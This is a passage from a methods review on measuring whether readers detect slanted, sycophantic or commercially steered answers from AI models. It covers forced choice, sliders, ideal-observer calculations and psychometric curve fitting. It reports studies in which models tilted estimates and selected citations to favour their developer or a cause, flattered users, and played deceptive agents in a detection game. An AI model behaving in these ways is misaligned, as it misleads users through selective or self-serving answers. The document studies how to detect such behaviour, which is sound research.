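The share of recommendations that go to promoted items is a suitable measure of slant for shopping studies, such as the book-shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. If sellers promote 4 of 20 comparable pairs of headphones, an assistant that ignores payment will still recommend a promoted pair about 20 percent of the time, so zero slant is a promoted share of 20 percent rather than 0. This holds only if the promoted pairs are no better or worse than the rest, which experimenters can arrange on average by choosing the promoted pairs at random.

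For numerical estimates, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, developed a measure that needs no correct answer. They asked models for quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes, and took each model's median answer as its baseline. They then added a note saying that an estimate above that number would send a donation to a good cause and an estimate below it would send one to a bad cause. In other trials, they reversed the two causes. A model that ignored the note would land on the good side half the time, so

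bias = 2 × (share of answers on the good side − 0.5)

Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, meaning 90 percent of their estimates were on the good side. GPT-5.6 scored 0.16, or 58 percent. The same method works on more ordinary questions. Claude models gave a lower probability that the "AI bubble" would burst when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when the user named another company.

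This measure records how often estimates fall on one side, not how far they move. An experimenter who wants to vary the size of the slant could divide the stated figure by the neutral one. If a battery lasts 30 hours in tests and the answer gives 33, the ratio is 1.1. This ratio is the closest equivalent in text to the gains used in redirected walking, where 1 also means no manipulation. In the giraffe example, though, the neutral figure is only the model's usual guess and could be badly wrong.

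### Steering by selection

An assistant can mislead people by choosing which true things to mention, without saying anything false or using a manipulative cue. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) treat sycophancy as this kind of bias and work out how it would affect someone who reasons perfectly but assumes that the assistant's examples are a fair sample.

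Suppose users think that headphones A and B are equally likely to have the better battery, and that 80 percent of reviews favor whichever pair really is better. Each user guesses A or B at random and asks the assistant for a review. An honest assistant picks one at random from all the reviews. If B is in fact better, users end up on average 68 percent confident in B. A sycophantic assistant instead picks a review as if the user's guess were correct. Users then end up on average 68 percent confident in whichever pair they guessed, so the average confidence in B across all users stays at 50 percent.

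Batista and Griffiths prove the general result. Let h be any hypothesis, d₀ what the user knew beforehand and d₁ the example the assistant supplies. Then, averaged over users and examples,

average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

The proof assumes that the probability of a user stating a hypothesis equals the probability they assign to it. The examples then follow the distribution that users already expected, so on average they can't shift anyone's beliefs toward the truth. But a user who keeps receiving examples that fit one guess becomes more and more certain of it.

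They tested this on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to discover the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. If someone guessed "increases by 2", a chatbot could confirm the guess by showing 8-10-12 or challenge it by showing 2-8-14, both of which obey the true rule.

| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
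|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To challenge the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1, with no instruction on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A fifth group, whose chatbot was told to be enthusiastic and validating, found the rule 11.8 percent of the time. The size of the random group's drop in confidence is uncertain, because 16 percent of them never gave a final rating. The experiment didn't measure whether people noticed the selection, but those who grew more confident are unlikely to have discounted the examples.

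Betley and colleagues found selection of this kind in career advice. In their test, a user choosing between an interesting job and a duller, better-paid one asked for research on whether interesting work matters. One well-known paper argues that employees can reshape a dull job, which is a reason to take the duller one. Claude Fable 5 cited this paper in 50 percent of answers when the duller job was at Anthropic, but in only 15 percent when taking it meant leaving Anthropic. The paper is real and relevant, so a user who sees a single answer has little to object to, and the pattern appears only across many answers.

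Selection is fairly easy to vary in steps. An experimenter could write 12 true statements about rent control, six for each side and all about equally strong, and build every answer from six of them. An answer with three from each side would have a dose of zero, and the dose would rise with splits of four to two, five to one and six to none. Length and writing quality would stay about the same at every dose, which avoids the main problem with the disgust texts. The weak point is the pool, because someone has to decide which arguments about rent control belong in it and how strong each one is. In the number puzzle, by contrast, the pool is every set of three even numbers.

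### Why sycophancy needs several scales

Sycophancy can take any of these forms. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviors studied in them into eight categories. The assistant may flatter the user's position (a checkable claim or an opinion) or the user as a person (their traits or emotions), and it may do each of these openly or through tone, framing and omission. Examples from four of the categories are accepting a wrong sum, leaving out the arguments against a user's opinion, calling a user who wrote a middling short story gifted, and softening criticism to spare the user's feelings. Of the 70 papers, 44 covered open agreement with false claims, and only one covered unspoken deference to the user's abilities.

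Measures of different categories can give opposite results. SycEval, which tests whether models give in when a user disputes a fact, ranked Gemini as the most sycophantic model it covered. ELEPHANT, which tests validation and framing in personal advice, ranked Gemini as the least, which suggests that the two tests measure different quantities. Ye and colleagues also cite an experiment by Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025) that steered agreement and praise separately within a model. An assistant could therefore have a high dose of praise and no dose of agreement, which a single number could not describe.

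Experts don't agree on what counts as sycophancy either. Ye and colleagues asked 106 of them to rate 24 behaviors from −3, highly non-sycophantic, to +3, highly sycophantic. Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, but deferential language averaged 0.21. Open and subtle flattery of a user's position received similar ratings. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.18, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. If experts differ this much, ordinary readers' answers to "Was this answer sycophantic?" would partly depend on how they define the word. It would be safer to ask whether the assistant praised the story more than it deserved, and to use a separate scale for each behavior.

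### Checks before the experiment

On any scale, a higher dose should look more slanted to readers, or at least no less slanted. Small increases in dose often fail this requirement. When Diallo and colleagues steered toward anger, perceived anger fell from 1.97 at strength 0.10 to 1.63 at 0.15 before rising again. *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026) describes similar reversals in replies made colder by changing a single unit inside a model. At the strongest settings, the replies became vaguer instead of colder.

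Experimenters can look for such reversals by having a separate group, told what to look for, rate every answer in advance. They need several raters per answer. In Diallo and colleagues' study, for emotions other than surprise, the reliability of a single rater was between 0.24 and 0.43, depending on the emotion, while the average of ten raters reached 0.71 to 0.87. The experimenters could then drop answers that are out of order, or use the ratings as the dose. If they use the ratings, the threshold compares ordinary readers with informed ones and no longer measures ordinary readers' response to a known intervention.

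The answers should also match in length, reading difficulty and comprehensibility, since observers in a forced-choice task will use any difference that helps them. Matching can miss qualities that weren't measured, so it helps to include control answers with similar damage but no slant. In the study of colder replies, the experimenters made this type of control by changing randomly chosen units instead. If readers pick out the control answers as often as the slanted ones, the experiment is measuring how noticeable the damage is.

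Readers who saw 40 answers about the same headphones would learn the real battery life and could spot exaggerations they had missed at the start. Results from one topic also may not apply to others. Akbulut and colleagues found that their model was much more persuasive about investments than about health supplements, although the comparison cards also differed between topics. Diallo and colleagues used 19 prompts, but each person saw only one, so differences between prompts are hard to separate from differences between readers. Giving each reader a mixture of topics would avoid this.

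Finally, experimenters have to check that the neutral version is neutral. Unsteered text in Diallo and colleagues' study already scored about 2.5 out of 7 for joy, so it would have been wrong to take s = 0 to mean "no joy". If two products are equally good, experimenters can swap their names, much as Betley and colleagues swapped companies. If the praise follows the name, the model's answers are slanted even without instructions. Arguments about rent control can't be swapped like this, but experimenters could ask supporters and opponents which way an answer leans, and adjust it until the two groups' complaints are about equally strong. That gives a workable zero, although it would shift with more extreme supporters or milder opponents.

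## Choosing what to show and what to ask

Even with a well-graded set of answers, an experiment's result depends on what else the reader sees and which question the reader answers. Suppose an answer about headphones A and B praises B slightly too much. An experimenter could show it next to an honest version and ask which is slanted. The experimenter could also show it alone and ask which product it favors, or whether it is slanted at all. Other options are to mix it with honest answers and ask which one is different, or to give the reader a slider that controls the slant.

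### One answer or two

Readers who see two versions side by side know that one is slanted, so a reluctance to accuse the assistant makes no difference. If the experimenter randomizes the order, guessing is right 50 percent of the time. The design estimates the smallest dose that readers can tell from an honest answer, but it doesn't show whether they would notice that dose in an answer they saw alone. A reader who knows nothing about headphones can see that one version calls B's battery life "good" and the other calls it "excellent", but a shopper normally sees only the version that says "excellent".

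Asking readers whether a single answer favors A or B gives a PSE and a threshold range, but no chance score. A reader who can't tell the direction gives the same mixture of replies at every dose, so the curve is flat. The main gap is that a reader who replies "favors B" doesn't necessarily suspect steering, since they may think B deserves it.

*AI's Political Architecture* describes a large American survey that asked a related question. Respondents read chatbots' answers on contested issues such as the death penalty and said whether each answer was slanted, and in which direction. Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats and independents did, although even Democrats saw some in three of the five main models. The neutral point therefore depends partly on the reader's politics. Readers who are unsure may also choose "not slanted", as unsure participants in the walking experiments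 probably chose "or not".

The question "Was this slanted?" has a chance level that varies from reader to reader. Readers who can't tell slanted answers from honest ones say "yes" equally often to both, but one might do so 5 percent of the time and another 60 percent. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 22.3 percent of the people a chatbot had tried to persuade reported any bias. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of people report bias after an honest conversation.

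### What the honest version gives away

People do much better when they have something to compare. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people 11 pairs of chatbot answers, one neutral and one manipulative in each pair, and asked whether either felt manipulative or deceptive. In one pair, a user asked which color of light helps with sleep, and the manipulative version added a list of products with prices. Thirty-one participants recognized this favoritism toward brands, but only 17 recognized excessive flattery in another pair.

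Participants could reply "neither", so this was not a strict forced choice. If the 17 who missed the flattery had been required to choose and had guessed, about half would have been right. The group's score would then have been about 75 percent, the usual threshold.

In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot whose answers included scripted manipulation. They could flag any answer during the conversation. Four out of five never flagged a manipulative answer, and the group as a whole flagged sycophancy only 4 percent of the time.

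The missing comparison probably explains part of the difference between the two studies, but other factors may have contributed. Shi and colleagues asked about every pair, whereas Poonsiriwong and colleagues relied on people to speak up while busy with something else. The manipulative answers also differed. A fair test would use the same answers in both designs and randomly assign people to one of them.

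Ratings can also lack a reference. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of an assistant. On a standard test, the ordinary version had agreed with users' stated views 71.7 percent of the time, and a version told to put agreement ahead of accuracy had done so 89.5 percent of the time. When a simulated user kept disputing the assistant's answers to factual questions, the ordinary version was right 59.6 percent of the time and the agreeable one 8.7 percent. Participants still rated the two versions similarly for respect, trust and satisfaction. They may not have noticed the extra agreement, or they may have noticed and not minded, and satisfaction ratings can't distinguish these possibilities.

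A side-by-side experiment measures what readers can tell apart, which may be far more than they notice in ordinary use, because most conversations have no second version to compare. Some ChatGPT users in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* did make their own comparisons.

One compromise is to pair answers on different topics. The reader might see a slanted answer about headphones and an honest one about kettles, and have to say which is slanted. This is still a forced choice, so reluctance to accuse has no effect, but the reader can't find the slant by comparing the answers word by word. Using different topics adds noise, because answers on some topics are more enthusiastic than others even without a slant. Experimenters can balance this across readers by slanting the kettle answer instead for half of them.

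### The question as a warning

Asking about slant also prompts people to look for it. Phishing researchers have faced the same problem for years. *Creative Persuasion* cites work by Parsons and colleagues, who found that people raise more false alerts when they know that a study is about phishing. The extra alerts may reflect a lower criterion rather than greater sensitivity. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load* also warns that telling participants the aim of a study makes them more suspicious and more analytical.

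A warning doesn't always have much effect. Poonsiriwong and colleagues briefed two of their five groups on manipulative tactics before the conversations began, and the typical participant in those groups still flagged nothing. People who are busy planning a trip may forget to look for manipulation.

An experimenter can measure what people notice without a warning by letting them use the assistant normally and asking about slant only at the end. This works once per person, because the question reveals the purpose of the study, whereas forced choice can collect 40 or more judgments from one reader. Testing seven doses with 100 people at each would take 700 people, and every point on the curve would still have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. One answer per person also isn't enough to estimate anyone's own threshold. It gives only a curve for the group, which may be shallow because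 thresholds differ between people, even if each person's own curve is steep.

Another option is to disguise the task. *Creative Persuasion* told 340 people that its study was about how people manage email. They sorted 20 messages for a fictional office manager by choosing actions that ranged from replying immediately to deleting the message. Half of the messages were phishing attempts. Readers could handle an assistant's answers for a colleague in the same way, deciding whether to pass each one on, check it or discard it. But someone might discard an honest answer for being too long, so the discard rate for slanted answers should be compared with the rate for honest ones.

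A high proportion of slanted answers can also put readers on guard. Laboratory studies of phishing often use equal numbers of fraudulent and genuine emails, although real inboxes contain far fewer fraudulent ones. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load* uses an equal mixture and acknowledges this problem, but notes that realistic proportions would require many more emails. If one answer in 20 were slanted, readers would have to read 800 answers to judge 40 slanted ones.

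An experimenter who wants several kinds of evidence from the same people should start with the task that reveals the least about the steering. Participants could first use the assistant and say whether anything seemed odd, then judge single answers, and finally compare pairs. In the reverse order, they would learn from the pairs what slant looks like before being tested on whether they notice it.

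### Finding the odd one out

In an odd-one-out task, participants see three answers, two honest and one slanted, and pick the one that is different. Guessing would be right 33 percent of the time. The experimenter never has to mention slant, so the task can test whether a slanted answer stands out to someone who isn't looking for it.

However, the reader then has to work out which differences matter. *Perceptual adjustment queries and an inverted measurement paradigm for low-rank metric learning* (Xu, McRae and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two apples with similar shapes but different colors, which nobody can judge as similar or not without more context. The problem is worse with text. If the two honest answers were identical, readers would pick the third only because it wasn't a copy. But if all three are worded differently, a reader may choose an honest answer because it is the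 only one with a bulleted list.

The model used earlier for forced choice, in which every answer produces a noisy amount of suspicion, predicts how much accuracy is lost when the experimenter leaves out the question about slant. A reader with a d′ of 0.95 would get 75 percent right with a pair. Given three answers, the same reader would score about 41 percent by finding the two that feel most alike and picking the remaining one, but about 62 percent if asked for the most slanted. The reader's sensitivity is the same in both cases. The first score is lower because the reader doesn't know whether to look for the most or the least suspicious answer, and irrelevant differences between real texts would lower it further.

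A correct choice also doesn't show what the reader noticed. Experimenters would need to ask why the reader chose that answer, and to include control trios with no slant.

### Letting the reader adjust the slant

In adjustment methods, the observer controls the stimulus. Xu and colleagues developed a modern version called the perceptual adjustment query, which combines a fixed reference item with a slider. In one of their examples, the slider gradually turns an apple into a pear, and the user stops when the picture no longer looks like the reference. In a simulation of learning how people judge similarity, about 600 slider responses were as informative as at least 1,000 comparisons or rankings. The simulated users made no errors, so the advantage might be smaller with real people.

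Chen, Alagapan and Pananjady (2026), in *Toward individual-level calibration in affect recognition with perceptual adjustment queries*, used sliders to measure how sensitive people are to facial expressions. They made sequences of 100 images in which a neutral face gradually became happy or sad. Participants moved a slider until the expression looked different from a reference face, and the distance gave each person's just-noticeable difference. Chen and colleagues then showed each participant pairs of faces separated by that distance and asked whether the expressions were the same. This is a same/different question, although they call it a 2AFC task, and a cautious participant could answer "same" every time.

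If the sliders had worked, the comparisons should have felt about equally difficult. Chen and colleagues tested this with 72 people, who also judged pairs separated by one distance chosen for everyone. After each block of four comparisons, participants said whether all four had been equally difficult. When personal distances replaced the shared one, 52 blocks changed from unequal to equal and 25 changed from equal to unequal. An earlier study of 52 people, which compared personal distances with an arbitrary fixed distance, found 47 changes to equal and 19 to unequal. Participants always did the personally adjusted comparisons last, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

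A reader could start with an honest answer and increase the slant until they notice it. This would be quick, but there is no correct place to stop, so the method has no chance level. One reader might stop at the first doubt while another waits until the slant is obvious, even if they perceive it equally well. The result could also depend on the starting point. The paper by Chen and colleagues describes stopping where the faces begin to look different and, elsewhere, starting from a neutral face and stopping where the two begin to look equivalent. These instructions approach the boundary from opposite directions. A reader who raises the slant in tiny steps could get used to it and stop late, as people in the redirected walking experiments may have done.

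The larger difficulty is that the material has to change smoothly as the slider moves. Chen and colleagues rejected several ways of generating faces because the images became blurred, changed the person's identity or skipped between expressions. Text has similar problems, because a small change in a steering vector can rewrite a whole paragraph, and the reader has to reread it at every position. A slider would suit material that changes in small, orderly steps, such as a stated battery life that rises from 30 hours to 31 and then 32.

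Sliders may be more useful for measuring influence. Xu and colleagues suggest asking how much a 10-minute taxi ride would have to cost to be as attractive as a 40-minute bus ride for $2. A shopper could likewise read about headphones B and adjust the price of headphones A until the two seemed equally good buys. If A's price settles at $80 after an honest description of B and at $70 after a slanted one, the slant was worth $10 to that shopper. This measures the slant's effect rather than how noticeable it was, since a shopper who noticed nothing could still settle on a different price.

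### Information that people don't use

A low score in any of these designs could mean that the text contains few signs of slant, or that readers fail to use the signs that are there. *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) compared human players with a computer program that judged the same conversations. The player is a detective who questions two AI agents about a fictional crime, such as an offensive email sent from a festival's account. One agent must tell the truth, while the other may lie. The player can ask each agent up to four questions and must then shut down the deceptive one. This is a forced choice, but not between matched versions of a single text.

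Visitors to an Italian science festival completed 415 games over three days and chose correctly in 235 of them, or 56.6 percent. That is unlikely to be luck, but only slightly better than guessing. Asking more questions didn't help much, since players who used all eight scored 56.4 percent. Most players asked both agents similar questions, with no clear benefit. Players who accused an agent directly were right 50.6 percent of the time, compared with 60.2 percent for those who didn't.

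The program used four features of the agents' replies: length, hedging words such as "perhaps", question marks and ellipses. It identified the deceptive agent in 75.6 percent of games. Deceptive agents hedged in 30 percent of replies, compared with 17 percent for truthful agents, and asked about three times as many questions in return. Their replies were also slightly shorter, averaging 71 words compared with 75. The forced-choice formula gives a d′ of about 0.24 for the players' score and about 0.98 for the program's.

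The conversations therefore contained useful evidence that most players missed. Candussio and colleagues suggest that players were checking what the agents claimed, while the best clues were in how the agents spoke. But the comparison favors the program, because it had learned from hundreds of other games labeled with the correct answers, while players had no such training and didn't know which clues mattered. A cruder rule, picking the agent that used fewer words, scored 60.8 percent. Its lead over the players is small enough to be chance, and the researchers knew from the data that deceptive agents wrote less.

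The clues may also be specific to this game. The deceptive agent was instructed to divert certain questions without answering directly, which would produce hedging and questions in return. A shopping assistant that favors B has no reason to talk that way. The agent could also choose when to lie, so the amount of deception varied from game to game, and nobody measured it.

The gap means that a human threshold in these experiments describes particular readers with particular habits, not the limit of what anyone could detect. Training or software might lower it. Telling readers after every trial whether they were right is itself a form of training, so the threshold may fall during the experiment. Experimenters can also use a trained classifier to check their materials for giveaways such as length.

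### What a perfect reader could detect

A classifier shows that a text contains at least a certain amount of evidence, but a better classifier might find more. When slant is a simple count, we can calculate the maximum evidence available to an ideal observer, an imaginary reader who uses all of it without error.

Suppose an honest assistant gives promoted products 20 percent of its recommendations, and a slanted one gives them 40 percent. The ideal observer sees n recommendations from each, knows which products are promoted, and picks the assistant with more of them. This is sometimes wrong because small samples vary. If each recommendation is independent, the observed shares differ by 0.20 on average, and the variance of that difference is

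(0.20 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.60) / n = 0.40 / n

The normal approximation treats the difference as if it followed a bell curve, which gives

proportion correct ≈ Φ(0.20 / √(0.40 / n))

This reaches 75 percent when the value in brackets is 0.674. Solving for n gives 4.5, so about 5 recommendations per side are enough. The approximation is rough for such small numbers, but an exact calculation for 5 recommendations, which settles ties by a coin toss, also gives 75 percent.

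If the promoted share rises only from 20 to 25 percent, the difference is 0.05 and the variance is 0.3475 / n. The ideal observer needs about 64 recommendations per side. The slant is a quarter as large but takes about 14 times as many recommendations to detect, because the number needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference.

An assistant that recommends four products at a time would need 16 answers to produce 64 recommendations. No shopper, however alert, could reliably detect the smaller slant in one conversation, but an auditor who collected hundreds of answers could. Real shoppers also have less information than the ideal observer because they often don't know which products are promoted.

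By the same calculation, a perfect reader who sees a single list, but already knows that an honest assistant would promote 20 percent, needs about 9 recommendations to tell 40 percent from 20 percent. That is about as many as two lists of 5 contain together, so a single list of that length can be as informative as the pair for someone who knows what an honest list looks like. A shopper who doesn't know this can't tell whether two promoted products out of five is normal.

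Thresholds also depend on how much text each trial contains. The ideal observer's threshold is a promoted share of about 40 percent when each side has 5 recommendations and about 25 percent when each side has 64. Experimenters should report the amount of text with the threshold, and anyone comparing two studies should check that readers saw similar amounts.

Human performance can then be compared with the ideal by computing efficiency, the square of the ratio of human d′ to ideal d′. Because d′ grows with the square root of the number of recommendations, a reader with half the ideal d′ does as well as an ideal reader who saw only a quarter of the list. A rough calculation for *RogueAI*, using the program in place of an ideal observer, gives an efficiency of about 6 percent.

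The choice of design depends on which of these quantities the experimenter wants:

| Research question | Design | Result from guessing or no effect | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest slant readers can tell from an honest answer? | Honest and slanted versions side by side | 50 percent correct | Whether they would notice it without the honest version |
| Can they still find it without a word-by-word comparison? | Forced choice between answers on different topics | 50 percent correct | What they notice when nobody asks |
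| How much slant sounds neutral? | One answer, "Does it favor A or B?" | A flat curve | Whether the reader thinks the lean is unfair |
| How often do readers report slant when asked to look for it? | One answer, "Was this slanted?", with honest answers mixed in | The same "yes" rate for honest and slanted answers | What they notice without a warning |
| How often do people notice during ordinary use? | A normal conversation with one question at the end, and different people at each dose | The rate of reports after an honest conversation | Any individual's threshold |
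| Does slant stand out if nobody mentions it? | Odd one out of three | 33 percent correct | Which difference the reader noticed |
| Roughly where does one reader begin to see slant? | A slider that controls the dose | No fixed value | How much evidence the reader wanted before stopping |
| How much does slant affect a choice? | A slider that sets the price at which two products seem equal | The price set after an honest description | Whether the reader noticed anything |
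| How much evidence of slant does the text contain? | An ideal observer or a trained classifier, judging pairs | 50 percent correct | What people do with that evidence |

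## Fitting the curve and estimating the threshold

Every design produces a count of answers at each dose. Experimenters estimate the threshold by fitting a curve to those counts, and how they fit it can move the estimate as much as a change of wording moved the limits in redirected walking.

### The equation

In *The psychometric function*, Wichmann and Hill (2001) give a general form that covers most of these tasks:

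ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − δ) F(x)

Here x is the dose, and ψ(x) is the probability that the reader gives the response we are counting, such as "correct" or "favors B". F is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 that represents the reader's perception. The other two parameters rescale F to lie between a floor and a ceiling, which reflect factors unrelated to perception.

The floor, γ, is the guess rate. It is 0.5 in strict 2AFC and the reader's false-alarm rate in a yes/no task.

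The curve's ceiling is 1 − δ, where δ is the lapse rate (many papers write λ). A reader who loses track of a paragraph or presses the wrong key can answer incorrectly even when the slant is blatant. In forced choice, an inattentive reader guesses correctly half the time, so someone who skims one passage in ten has a lapse rate of 0.05. That reader's curve runs from 50 to 95 percent correct, with a midpoint of 72.5 percent instead of 75.

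A signed comparison has no guessing floor, but lapses can occur at both ends of the curve. The same equation applies with γ set equal to δ, so a lapse rate of 0.02 gives a curve that runs from 2 to 98 percent.

For F, most researchers choose either the logistic function or the cumulative normal, the running total of a bell curve. Each needs two numbers, one for location and one for steepness. Moscatelli, Mezzetti and Lacquaniti (2012), in *Modeling psychophysical data at the population-level*, say that data rarely show which fits better. The logistic is easier to compute, while the cumulative normal connects directly to signal detection theory. The choice has little effect on a threshold, because the two curves never differ by more than about 1.5 percentage points if they have the same 25 and 75 percent points.

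### A worked example

The reader and data in this example are invented. The reader supports rent control and reads 140 answers about it. Each answer leans by one of seven doses, from −3 (strongly against the reader's view) to +3 (strongly with it), with 20 answers at each dose. After each answer, the reader says either "leans my way" or "leans against me".

| Lean | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
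|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Leans my way", out of 20 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 13 | 17 | 19 |
| Fitted curve | 1% | 5% | 14% | 35% | 65% | 86% | 95% |

The usual way to fit the curve is maximum likelihood. For any candidate curve, a computer can calculate how probable these exact counts would be if the curve were true. With y "my way" answers out of n at each lean, the logarithm of that probability is, apart from a constant,

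sum over leans of [ y log ψ(x) + (n − y) log(1 − ψ(x)) ]

The computer then searches for the curve that makes this sum largest. Using a logistic curve and assuming no lapses, the best fit here is, after rounding,

log-odds of "leans my way" = −0.6 + 1.2x

The log-odds of an answer with probability p are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), which is zero when p is 50 percent. The observed counts would be about 22 times less probable under a curve of the same steepness centered on a lean of zero than under the fitted curve, which is evidence that the reader's point of subjective equality is not at zero.

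The −0.6 means that this reader has a 35 percent probability of saying "leans my way" when the answer is balanced (x = 0), so they hear a balanced answer as hostile about two times in three. The 1.2 is the steepness of the curve, and each extra unit of lean multiplies the odds of "leans my way" by e^1.2, or about 3.3.

The PSE is where the log-odds are zero, at 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5. An answer tilted half a unit toward the reader's own view sounds even-handed. The 25 and 75 percent points lie ln 3 / 1.2 = 0.92 on either side of the PSE, so the threshold range runs from −0.42 to 1.42.

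A lean of +1 falls inside that range. An assistant could tilt its answers one unit in this reader's favor, and the reader would still call 35 percent of them hostile. A lean of −1 falls outside the range, and the reader recognizes it as hostile 86 percent of the time. If real readers had PSEs like this one, they would notice a lean against them more easily than an equal lean in their favor. This holds only if the PSE reflects what the reader perceives rather than how the reader answers when unsure.

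### How certain the estimate is

The fitted values would differ if the same reader repeated the experiment, and a bootstrap estimates by how much. It simulates 140 new answers from the fitted curve, fits a new curve to them and records the PSE. After a few thousand repetitions, the range containing the middle 95 percent of the simulated PSEs serves as a 95 percent confidence interval.

For the invented reader, the 95 percent interval for the PSE is about 0.1 to 0.9, using a standard approximation that should agree closely with a bootstrap. The width of the threshold range, estimated at 1.8, could be anywhere from 1.4 to 2.6. So 140 answers are enough to show that this reader's PSE is above zero, but not to estimate it precisely, and the estimate of how well the reader discriminates is even less precise.

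### What a single slip can do

Researchers often fix δ at zero, which assumes that nobody ever presses the wrong key. Wichmann and Hill use a hypothetical observer to show the danger. The observer has completed 299 of 300 forced-choice trials and has made no errors at the strongest stimulus. On the last trial, also at the strongest stimulus, the observer blinks, guesses and is wrong. That one error lowers the slope of the fitted curve from 1.045 to 0.560.

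One trial can change the fit this much because of the logarithm in the likelihood. The original curve gave an error at that strength a probability of about 1 in 300 trillion, so a single error reduces the curve's likelihood almost to zero. With the ceiling fixed at 100 percent, the error can only be made more probable by flattening the whole curve. When Wichmann and Hill let δ vary, a fitted lapse rate of 1.4 percent accounted for the error, and the slope stayed at 1.062.

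The error in that example occurs where it distorts the results most. The invented rent control reader's results are less sensitive to a single error, because the doses are closer together and the curve is shallower. If that reader hit the wrong key once at a lean of −3, the threshold range would widen by about a tenth.

Wichmann and Hill also ran 672,000 simulated experiments. When observers lapsed and the fit assumed that they didn't, the estimated slope was up to 30 percent too shallow. Extra trials narrowed the confidence interval without reducing this error, so the interval often excluded the true value. Wichmann and Hill recommend estimating δ along with the other parameters but limiting it to between 0 and 0.06, since a higher rate usually means that something went wrong with the experiment.

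Capping the lapse rate δ at 0.06 suits practiced observers watching brief flashes, but people reading hundreds of words at a time may skim much more often. Someone who skims one passage in five has a lapse rate of 0.10 in forced choice, and the cap would make the remaining errors look like poor discrimination.

The remedy is also disputed. Wichmann and Hill reported that letting δ vary made the estimates "essentially unbiased" given enough trials. Prins tried to reproduce this result in *The lapse rate revisited* (2012) but found systematic errors in both thresholds and slopes. According to the documentation of the Palamedes Toolbox, a software package for fitting these curves, a free lapse rate causes trouble when few or no trials fall where the curve is near its ceiling. Such data contain almost no information about lapses, so a low ceiling and a shallow slope can fit them about equally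 well.

The dispute suggests that experiments on slant should include some answers so blatantly slanted that any attentive reader would get them right, because errors on those answers can only be lapses. These answers take time to read and provide little information about the threshold, so experimenters may be tempted to leave them out.

The generalized linear model, a standard tool for fitting these curves, fixes the floor at 0 and the ceiling at 1, as *Modeling Psychophysical Data in R* (Balestrucci, Mezzetti and colleagues, 2025) explains. The two-number logistic used to estimate the 2010 redirected walking thresholds makes the same assumption, so any wrong button presses in that experiment would have made the threshold range look wider than it was.

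### Many readers, one curve

Researchers studying an AI assistant usually want to describe its users in general, but fitting one curve to everyone's pooled answers can give a misleading slope. *On being SMARTer than Vincent*, an article on the Psychonomic Society's website, illustrates this with five imaginary people who solve problems of increasing difficulty. Each person's errors rise equally steeply but start rising at a different difficulty, so the average of the five curves is much shallower than any of them.

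For cumulative normal curves, the size of the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that each reader's curve has a standard deviation of 1, and that PSEs differ across readers with a standard deviation of 1. An answer from a randomly chosen reader then carries two independent sources of variation, and their variances add:

pooled standard deviation = √(1² + 1²) = 1.41

A threshold range is 1.35 standard deviations wide. If each reader's curve has a standard deviation of 1 unit, and PSEs vary between readers by the same amount, each reader's range is 1.35 units wide. The pooled range is 1.91 units, or 41 percent wider, although no reader has a range that wide. If PSEs varied twice as much, the pooled range would be more than double the individual one. An experimenter who treated the pooled range as a typical reader's would greatly underestimate how well readers can tell slanted answers from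 balanced ones.

Pooling probably distorted the redirected walking results only modestly. The spread of individual PSEs in the 2010 rotation experiment suggests a standard deviation of about 0.16. Applying the same calculation in reverse suggests that pooling widened the published range by only about 8 percent. The distortion could be much worse for political slant, because supporters and opponents of rent control may have neutral points on opposite sides of zero.

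Pooling data across participants remains common. *Sensitivity to Redirected Walking Considering Gaze, Posture, and Luminance* fitted its curves to responses averaged across participants. *On Rotation Gains Within and Beyond Perceptual Limitations for Seated VR* (2022) also fitted pooled curves, but printed each participant's PSE and thresholds next to the curves, so readers can see how much people differed.

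The alternative is to fit a curve to each person and average the thresholds, but a few extreme values can distort the average when each person contributes few trials. In a shorter account of their rotation experiment, *Estimation of Rotation Gain Thresholds for Redirected Walking Considering FOV and Gender*, Williams and Peck fitted a curve to each participant's 72 trials per field of view. With the wide view, the individual upper thresholds averaged 1.60, whereas the pooled curve gave 1.44. This is probably because a few people had nearly flat curves, whose thresholds lie far from the center and pull up the average.

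Averaging individual estimates also ignores how reliable each one is. A reader who finished 20 trials counts as much as one who finished 200. Moscatelli and colleagues recommend mixed models, which fit everyone's answers at once while allowing for differences between people. In their comparisons, mixed models gave similar estimates to the two-step method but were better at detecting real effects, without producing too many false positives.

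### Readers and texts in the same model

A mixed model for the rent control example could look like this:

log-odds for reader i and text j = −0.6 + uᵢ + wⱼ + (1.2 + vᵢ) x

The −0.6 and 1.2 now describe a typical reader and a typical text. For reader i, uᵢ shifts the curve sideways and vᵢ makes it steeper or shallower. A reader with a uᵢ of +0.6 has a PSE of zero. Similarly, wⱼ shifts the curve sideways for text j. An answer may sound more hostile than others with the same lean, perhaps because it opens with the opposing case. If its wⱼ is −0.6, the typical reader's PSE for that answer moves from 0.5 to 1.

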